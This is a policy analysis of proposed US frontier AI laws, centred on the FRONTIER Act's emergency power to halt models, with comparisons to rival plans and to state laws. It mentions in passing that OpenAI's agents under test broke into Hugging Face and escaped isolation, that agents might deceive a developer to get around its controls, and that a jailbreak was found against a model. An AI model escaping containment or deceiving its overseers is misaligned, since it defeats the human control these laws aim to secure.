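A developer would also choose its own reviewer. Bullock warns that auditors will compete to cause the least trouble when companies pick and pay them under Illinois law, but thinks federal licensing could prevent this. Under H.R. 9925, the under secretary could help prevent it by revoking a reviewer's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, or by ordering an extra assessment at any time. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this design because it uses the industry's specialists and leaves Commerce to set licensing standards.

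The reviewer's advice isn't binding, though. A company has 14 days to describe what it will do about a recommendation, and the reviewer then has seven days to say whether it considers that adequate. The bill lists penalties for failing to hire a reviewer, give it access, respond or publish, but not for responding that the company disagrees. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but the bill leaves that to the under secretary. Bullock had criticised the June draft for the same gap.

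### How the secretary could stop a model

Section 8 gives the emergency power to the commerce secretary personally. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need their agreement. An order can suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model, so it can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The secretary could also issue a narrower order that bars certain users, blocks one kind of request, or allows a release once a particular safeguard is in place.

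The process has up to three steps, since a hearing takes place only if the developer asks for one.

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the secretary decides there is no time for that, the order must come with a written explanation.
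2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer sees all the information behind the order, and the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. **Final order.** The secretary needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If Commerce has published test methods that bear on the question, it must apply them first and attach the results.

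A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must lift an order when the developer meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

These protections go far beyond what Anthropic received in June, but they are thin during the first 45 days. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary picks, would review the secretary's own decision. By contrast, a pilot whose licence the FAA takes away in an emergency can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't answer to the FAA. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, though four congressional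 committees would get a copy of those within three days.

No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A company that thought an order punished it for its political views might not fit that exception, although judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could cancel a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, which is the ordinary check Congress removed from export controls.

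The Center for American Progress says any power to restrict a model should come with disclosure, judicial review and a way for Congress to override the executive. Section 8 provides some disclosure and, eventually, judicial review. Congress could override an order only by passing another law.

Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. A wilful violation would also be a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. Orders would cover modified copies of a model and, unless they provide otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. They would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, so they would do little about other people who had already downloaded a model's weights.

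### Would section 8 bind the president?

One clause of the FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or official, "including the President", may limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause the same way. It would apply only when that risk is the stated or provable reason for the limit, though the risk need only be a substantial part of the reason. It would cover conditions on a release as well as outright bans. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue without waiting 45 days.

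A president might still claim a constitutional power to act during an attack. But under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, the president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress, and this clause would make that will about as clear as a statute can.

The bigger gap is that section 8 depends on Commerce's reason for acting. Suppose Commerce fears that Chinese spies will use a model to steal military designs. That is a serious national security problem, but it may not involve 50 casualties or a billion dollars in property losses. Commerce could then use export controls again and argue that section 8 doesn't apply. This is plausible because Lutnick's June letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. A developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of Commerce's real motive.

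The clause would also do little about government requests to restrict models. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. If the White House asked over catastrophic risk, OpenAI could argue that the request was improper because it had the effect of restricting a model. But a company that complied to keep the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue.

### The June 2026 order under section 8

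Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very probably used enough computing power to count as frontier models. It is harder to say whether Amazon's jailbreak created a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident and happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. Lost or damaged data can count as property, but a fall in share price does not.

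Based on the published evidence, the results Amazon's researchers got from Fable fall well short of this. To meet it, someone would have to turn their demonstration code into a working attack on a widely used system, and the attack would have to cause enormous damage before anyone fixed the flaw.

Commerce would answer that the flaws were a sign of a larger risk. If one technique got past Fable's safeguards, others might too, and those safeguards protected a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. A single attack on a power grid could easily cost more than a billion dollars. The bill sets no minimum probability, so a small chance of a very large loss might count as "material".

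Anthropic's best factual argument was that weaker models could do the same things. The bill leaves unclear whether that argument would work. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which helps Anthropic because anyone could use several of the models it tested. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for general-purpose AI. Commerce could argue that Congress therefore meant to disregard comparisons with other AI models. Anthropic could reply that Fable doesn't materially contribute to an attack if the attacker could get the same help from another model. Anthropic would probably have the stronger argument, but the sponsors should settle the question in the bill's text.

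The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present for years without causing harm, so the word "imminent" adds little. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran asked whether serious harm was substantially likely to occur before the normal process could finish. A similar definition in the bill would require a secretary to explain why the matter could not wait for that process.

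So a narrow jailbreak like this one probably should not support a final order. In practice, it could still have supported a provisional order, because Lutnick needed only a preliminary determination and no court could have checked whether that determination met the statutory test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak | Nothing yet; a jailbreak alone is not a critical safety incident |
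| June 12, afternoon | Officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or a written reason for skipping them |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Commerce sent its letter | A provisional order stating its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it |
| June 15 | Anthropic was negotiating with officials | Copies to four congressional committees by this date |
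| June 22 | Both models were still offline | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| June 26 | Commerce let named organisations use Mythos | A published decision lifting part of the order |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the controls | A published decision lifting the rest, and notice to Congress by July 7 |
| July 27 | Fable had been back for almost four weeks | The provisional order would have lapsed if still in force, unless a final order had replaced it |

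The bill doesn't set how long a developer gets to cure a problem, so officials could have argued that 90 minutes was enough, but Anthropic would at least have known what it had to cure. Lutnick could also have written a much narrower order, such as one requiring a filter like the one Anthropic later built against Amazon's technique. If the order had made that filter the condition for restoring Fable, Lutnick would have had to lift the order once Anthropic met the condition.

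The formal remedies would not have been much faster than negotiation. If Anthropic had asked Lutnick to lift the order on Monday, June 15, he could have waited until June 29 to answer, one day before he actually withdrew the controls. A hearing requested that Monday could have run until July 15. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, could not have argued in any court that Commerce had exceeded the statute.

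The bill forbids a second provisional order on substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Under that rule, Lutnick could not have kept the option of reimposing his order whenever circumstances changed after he lifted it. This may be the most useful protection in section 8 for a company deciding whether to build its products on Fable.

If Anthropic had ignored the order for all 18 days, the maximum civil penalty would have been $180 million. The bill doesn't define a single violation, so a court could have counted each model separately and doubled the penalty to $360 million. A company that only just qualifies as very large has $5 billion in revenue over three years, and $180 million is less than 4 per cent of that. Prison is the stronger deterrent for executives. The Justice Department could also ask for an injunction, which the court would have to grant if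 it found that Anthropic was violating the order.

### What the bill leaves out

**Approval before release.** A developer could release a model and publish its transparency report on the same day, even if the report described alarming test results. The outside reviewer couldn't delay the release. It would have to report only every six months, and Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in less time than that. It could report more often, and it would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who wouldn't have to act.

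The sponsors deliberately left out a general approval requirement. Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised it for covering only a handful of companies. The omission is defensible because today's tests cannot support a reliable pass mark. The bill could still require companies to give the reviewer a few weeks with each major model before launch.

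**Investigative powers.** The under secretary could not issue subpoenas or inspect a laboratory. An incident report would need to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless regulations require more. This gap is smaller for the very large companies, because the under secretary could order a new outside assessment and see the material behind it. At the lower levels, officials would have to rely mostly on what a company chose to tell them. That can go badly if the company leaves out a crucial fact, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

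**Whistleblower protection.** The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock thought this too weak, because state laws already protect such reports and a dangerous project may be legal. Trahan's office had indicated that it might strengthen the section, but H.R. 9925 has no such protection. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could send confidential incident reports to the government, but the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since Senator Chuck Grassley already has a bill that would protect employees who warn of serious dangers.

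H.R. 9925 authorises no funding, whereas the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The bill's fees cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, with public comment on each, and would then have to license reviewers and read every incident report from developers. The bill's heaviest duty, which requires very large developers to have a reviewer, would begin only a year after the under secretary licenses the first reviewer able to take on the job, so an office without staff could postpone it indefinitely.

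In June, the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to authorise funding for the centre. H.R. 9925 does not mention CAISI, so Congress would still have to decide whether the centre's testers would work for the new under secretary.

**Senate confirmation.** The secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, so the Senate would have no chance to question a candidate about ties to the industry. An under secretary who owed the job to the secretary might also hesitate to advise against an order the secretary wanted. However, the Constitution allows this kind of appointment for lesser officials, and the secretary, who signs the emergency orders, does need Senate confirmation. The revised version would create an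 Office of AI Security inside Commerce, whose head would apparently need Senate confirmation.

The sponsors' statements in July did not mention whistleblowers, funding or confirmation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to a general answer when he called the bill "not perfect" and a first step, and argued that Congress needed something it could pass.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Subramanyam proposed amending the bill to add rules on how developers contain models, and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text requires developers to explain how they keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, but not how they keep a model under test from reaching other people's computers. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in within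 72 hours as a loss of control, but the bill would not have specifically required it to isolate the agents beforehand. An amendment could require isolation during risky tests and leave the technical details to regulations, which the under secretary could update as models found new ways to escape isolation.

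## How do the other proposals for a federal law differ?

The proposals differ mainly over who could stop a dangerous model. OpenAI would let government testers criticise a release but not block it. Anthropic would let an agency block models after specific violations, possibly only with a court's approval. Other plans would let officials decide, either before every major release or only in an emergency. None was law by early December 2026.

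Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill for mandatory evaluation in September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both be subject to the rules they propose, published their plans in June 2026. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" in July. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a full plan in August, and three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act in November.

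| Plan | Who judges the model | What triggers action | What the government may do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outside evaluator, whose work an agency checks | One of four listed violations | Fine the developer, bar its further models or, in extreme cases, restrict existing ones | A court; in one version the agency has to sue first |
| OpenAI | CAISI | The coming release of one of the most capable models | Test the model and recommend safeguards | The developer, which may release the model anyway |
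| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department | Deployment of a covered model | Forbid deployment until the developer complies with the testing programme | Presumably the courts; Congress would decide on any later licensing |
| Kill switch bill | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Order a shutdown or a restriction | Presumably the courts |
| ARI | A government regulator, perhaps with approved private bodies later | A breach of government standards, or an imminent threat they don't cover | Penalise the developer; prohibit, restrict or pause deployment | The courts, promptly in an emergency |
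| SAFE AI Act | Outside reviewers, under government oversight | A violation, or a serious and immediate danger | Impose civil penalties; stop a model in an emergency | The sponsors promise "due process" |

### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic published its framework two days before the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory that spends that much but sells nothing would therefore have much heavier duties than under the FRONTIER Act, whose higher levels require both revenue and spending.

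The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would test for each and publish an overall risk report at least every six months. It would also have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own review, including a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. The developer could protect trade secrets but generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing criticism, a freedom METR didn't have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

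Anthropic lists several ways to block a model and doesn't commit to one. In the main option, an agency could act only if it found one of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

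Only the last of these depends on how dangerous the model is. If an evaluator had three days with a model and got no answers to its questions, the agency could bar the developer from deploying further models until someone had done the evaluation properly. It wouldn't have to prove the model was dangerous. A judge can check facts like these much more easily than the meaning of a test score.

Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency that legislators could combine. They could require the agency to sue for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent dangers, or let it impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary acts first, and the company could then have almost no access to a court for 45 days.

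Another, riskier limit would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If intelligence officers learned that a hostile state was about to use a model in an attack, but neither the developer nor the evaluator had found a significant risk, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic also hopes that government will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. The agency's finding would then be the evaluation, so the limit would have little effect unless Congress kept the testers separate from the enforcers.

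The June order would have been very hard to issue under these limits. Officials would have needed a qualified, independent evaluator to confirm that the jailbreak created a significant risk of catastrophe, and perhaps a judge to agree. Amazon found the jailbreak but could not have been that evaluator, because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic wrote the plan before that dispute, but any developer gains from rules that make its products hard to withdraw.

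The incident rules are also fairly lenient. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, and loss of control would count only if it caused death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified as a loss of control, though it might have qualified on a separate ground if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

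### OpenAI's test without a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reprints with a commentary, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide what to do and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

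OpenAI wants several kinds of experts to examine a model and opposes a "single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants developers to keep releasing models in stages and learning from each one. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a government censor from standing between a company and its users. Publicity would probably be enough in many cases, because a company that ignored a published warning from CAISI would look bad to its customers, and even worse to a jury if it were sued.

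An approach based on disclosure and damages would work least well against a catastrophe, which neither can undo. OpenAI's blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms, but Khan points out that it doesn't define the standard of care a court should apply. Congress might define one. A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

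The deadline is a bigger weakness. If CAISI missed it, the model would go through automatically, and CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies submitted models at once. American drug law had a similar default until 1962, although officials could at least refuse a medicine. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. OpenAI could accept that without giving up its main principle, since the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

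The compulsory test would apply only to public releases. For models that a company uses internally, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessors would look first at how far AI is speeding up its own development, and at security and internal monitoring. The findings would go to CAISI to help officials judge whether the country needs stricter rules.

### Testing as a condition of release

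Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge. Developers would have to give it information about their products before deploying them, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). The department would run standardised tests, some classified, and have red teams attack the models. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity.

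Complying with the programme is different from passing a test. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, requires a plan for Congress that uses the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Officials would therefore gather evidence first and Congress could decide later whether to set a pass mark, which suits today's imprecise tests.

The bill could still give officials a lot of control over timing. Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more information, and an official could delay a model the same way, whether to protect the public or to punish the company. A firm deadline for the department would matter as much as the daily fine.

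The Energy Department's best qualification is its national laboratories, which already do classified work on weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants those laboratories to help lead the testing, along with government experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

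*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for a full gate, in which CAISI would decide whether each model was safe enough to release and hold back those with unacceptable risks. Third Way considers this straightforward because everyone understands the role of a government regulator. It would be clear who was responsible, but today's tests can't support a reliable pass mark, so developers would rely more on CAISI's judgement than on a published standard.

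### Powers for an emergency

Lieu's kill switch bill came out on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could also restrict a model without shutting it down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

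Requiring a working off switch is sensible whoever has the power to use it. Engineers can test it in advance, and a company that has practised a shutdown is less likely to discover during an attack that some copies of a model are still running. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a switch can't stop other people from running published weights on their own computers.

Homeland Security includes CISA, so it has expertise in attacks on infrastructure. But the government's main public testers of frontier models work at CAISI, in a different department. In an emergency, the official with the power to shut down a model might therefore have to rely on another department for evidence.

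*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, a website on managing AI risk, argues that authorising a shutdown is the easy part of writing such a law, and that companies also need to know what evidence would justify one and who may order it. The June dispute over the severity of Fable's jailbreak supports this argument.

The SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and it would also impose routine duties on developers. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on developers' work and civil penalties. States could adopt stronger protections.

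That is close to the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors were revising it at about the same time. A merged bill looks possible, since both plans now combine disclosure, outside review and an emergency power, and leave room for stronger state laws. Beyer said the SAFE AI sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the bill's text and working with the relevant committees.

### Standards written by the government

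ARI's main complaint is that developers still set their own standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its safety commitments over the previous two years. It lists six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers may advise on safety standards but not set them alone.
- Standards are mandatory, and a government authority has the final say over them.
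- Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before public release, add safeguards where needed and keep evaluating afterwards.
- A clear and fair procedure exists for stopping or restricting a model in the most serious cases.
- Someone independent verifies that developers meet the standards. Government does this at first.
- Federal law displaces state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

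ARI and Anthropic agree on much, including outside scrutiny and a defined procedure for blocking models. They differ most over whose judgement the law should rely on. Anthropic's main option relies on the developer's own risk assessment and an evaluator's opinion of it, while ARI wants the regulator to decide what counts as adequate protection. ARI's detailed plan would have the government examine every covered developer from the start. Accredited private bodies could join in later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

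ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would bar the regulator from ever lowering a standard. This would stop a future administration from quietly weakening the rules, but it could also preserve a requirement that turned out to be useless, unless the regulator could still replace outdated tests. If an imminent threat emerged before the standards could address it, officials could use a separate emergency power, subject to prompt court review.

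*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what government standards might look like. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants.

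Permanent examiners could see what a company does with a model months before release, which a test at launch would miss. But they might grow too close to the people they supervise, as some FAA managers did with Boeing. A hazard scale needs reliable measurements. Biologists can base a laboratory's safety level on the germ it handles, but AI evaluators still disagree about how much a model would help someone make a dangerous germ.

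Government-set standards have support well beyond AI specialists. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for them. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition also called for mandatory independent audits and for evaluation before both internal and public deployment. In October, ARI proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

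### The case against a mandatory gate

President Trump's objection concerns competition with China. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when he called off the first version of his executive order in May, he said such an order "gets in the way" of leading China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has made a similar argument for "light" regulation. If American companies have to wait for officials and Chinese companies don't, foreign customers may buy Chinese products and so fund the next generation of Chinese models.

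A review before release doesn't stop research, though, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. The shortest estimate of the lead over open models in hacking is four months. A review of four to six weeks would delay public access by roughly a quarter to a third of that time, but it would not shrink the technical lead itself. Customers can also plan around a fixed review, which they could not do when Commerce took Fable away without warning. The argument about China is much stronger for American open models, because a required review could keep them off the market permanently while Chinese ones remained free to download.

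Opponents also worry about the burden on smaller developers. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Supporters usually respond by proposing high thresholds for when the rules apply, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors do in a statement on Capitol Releases.

That answers most of the objection about money, since a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research can afford an evaluator. Getting tested promptly may be harder. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and a newcomer could find them all busy with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Congress could guarantee each covered company a review date, or fund enough government testers to prevent a queue. Neither would help the many small businesses that build on other companies' models, because they would still get each new version later.

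The hardest objection to dismiss is that regulation will protect the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose rules that resemble what they already do, including publishing safety frameworks and using outside testing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI's plan would also have CAISI develop some of its test methods with the developers. Khan warns that a neutral law based on tests the industry designed would amount to "an industry regime".

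This is a good reason to keep companies from writing the tests, as ARI concludes. It is a weaker reason to oppose a law, because the present arrangement also favours the largest companies. Three of them commented on a draft of the White House framework, which the public still can't read. With a statute, a smaller company could at least read the rules, comment on new regulations and sue if officials applied them unequally.

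Cruz has instead introduced a "sandbox" bill that would let companies seek waivers of up to ten years from federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* attacks the bill as a way to deregulate far beyond AI. The bill also does little about favouritism, because somebody has to decide which companies get a waiver, and firms with good lobbyists are likely to do well.

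### What could pass after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have already signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

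The change also affects who controls the committees, which matters for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. In September 2025, the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs and Hawley isn't on. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Cantwell, who has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, would normally take over as chair in January.

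Some senior Republicans had been working on a bill before the election. On July 30, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that she and the majority leader, John Thune, would advance one "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Cruz joined the negotiations (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On September 10, Gold wrote that senators might introduce the bill the following week (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Congress had still passed nothing by early December.

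Democrats can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. The White House has been clearer about what it opposes than about what it would sign. It was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the House draft appeared in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) interprets Trump's executive order as favouring voluntary engagement and expressly rejecting mandatory licensing. The administration wants a federal law to replace the varied state ones, so Democrats have something to trade. But the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both leave stronger state laws in place, which removes the part the White House wanted most.

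A law that requires disclosure and outside testing, with a narrow emergency power, therefore has a better chance of becoming law than one that requires premarket approval. Trump would find it hard to argue that the government should never stop a model, since his administration stopped two. He could still object to court review and deadlines that limited his officials' discretion.

Congress also has to settle which committees are in charge. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. In the House, the Science Committee has approved the CAISI bill, as Roll Call reported, while committees were still fighting over the FRONTIER Act in late November. The choice of agency affects which committees can claim a bill. If a bill relies on Homeland Security, the committee overseeing that department has a reason to claim it, while a bill that relies on the Energy Department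 involves different members. Some legislators may therefore prefer an agency because their committee oversees it, whether or not it has the best testers.

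## Who can set aside state AI laws?

Congress can override, or "preempt", a state AI law by passing a statute. A president acting alone can't, but he can sue the state, try to withhold federal money, or ask agencies to use powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. President Trump ordered all three in December 2025. California's frontier AI law took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois have since completed theirs.

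### What the three states require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws borrow much of SB 53's wording. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

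A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of its models. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter report and disclose serious incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers.

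The three state measures differ mostly in deadlines, audits and paperwork. The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
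| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

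A developer can obey all three state laws by following the strictest rule on each point. A report sent within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The extra work is reporting to three state governments, registering with two and hiring an auditor for one, which is a minor burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

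Lawyers nonetheless describe the result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits better now, but the second could come true because New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements and other states may choose different thresholds. A Michigan bill described by CSIS, for example, has no revenue test and would cover a developer that spent $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in total over the previous year.

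The laws are also fairly weak. None of them lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous. They use the same narrow definition of loss of control as Anthropic's plan, and the Hugging Face break-in would not have met it. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

### Why preemption needs a statute

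Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, or when Congress has reserved a subject for itself. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

Two Supreme Court cases about pigs in California show the difference a federal statute makes. In 2012 the Court struck down California's rules on how slaughterhouses treated pigs that could not walk, because the Federal Meat Inspection Act barred states from adding such requirements. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The challengers had no federal statute to rely on and argued instead that the Constitution itself stops a state from burdening trade between states.

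### The December 2025 order

Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes a similar argument about AI. It objects that state laws create "50 different regulatory regimes" and reach beyond state borders. Trump asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told the federal government to act against state laws by other means until one exists.

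**Lawsuits.** The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The 2023 pork case makes it hard to win a claim that states are regulating beyond their borders, since the three frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike. A First Amendment claim looks more promising because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and these laws mainly require developers to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. California could reply that a safety framework describes a company's own product and safety practices, and that the leading developers were already publishing such documents.

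The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws were to lose the part of their federal broadband money not used for building networks. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach only the conditions that the grant statute allows, and the order acknowledges this limit for the broadband money. But a governor who needs the grant this year may accept a condition before a court can rule on whether it is legal.

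**Other agencies.** Trump told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC would have to base its authority over AI models on statutes written for communications, much as Commerce tried to base its authority over Fable on a statute about exports. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". That explanation would have little to do with the frontier laws, which don't regulate what models answer.

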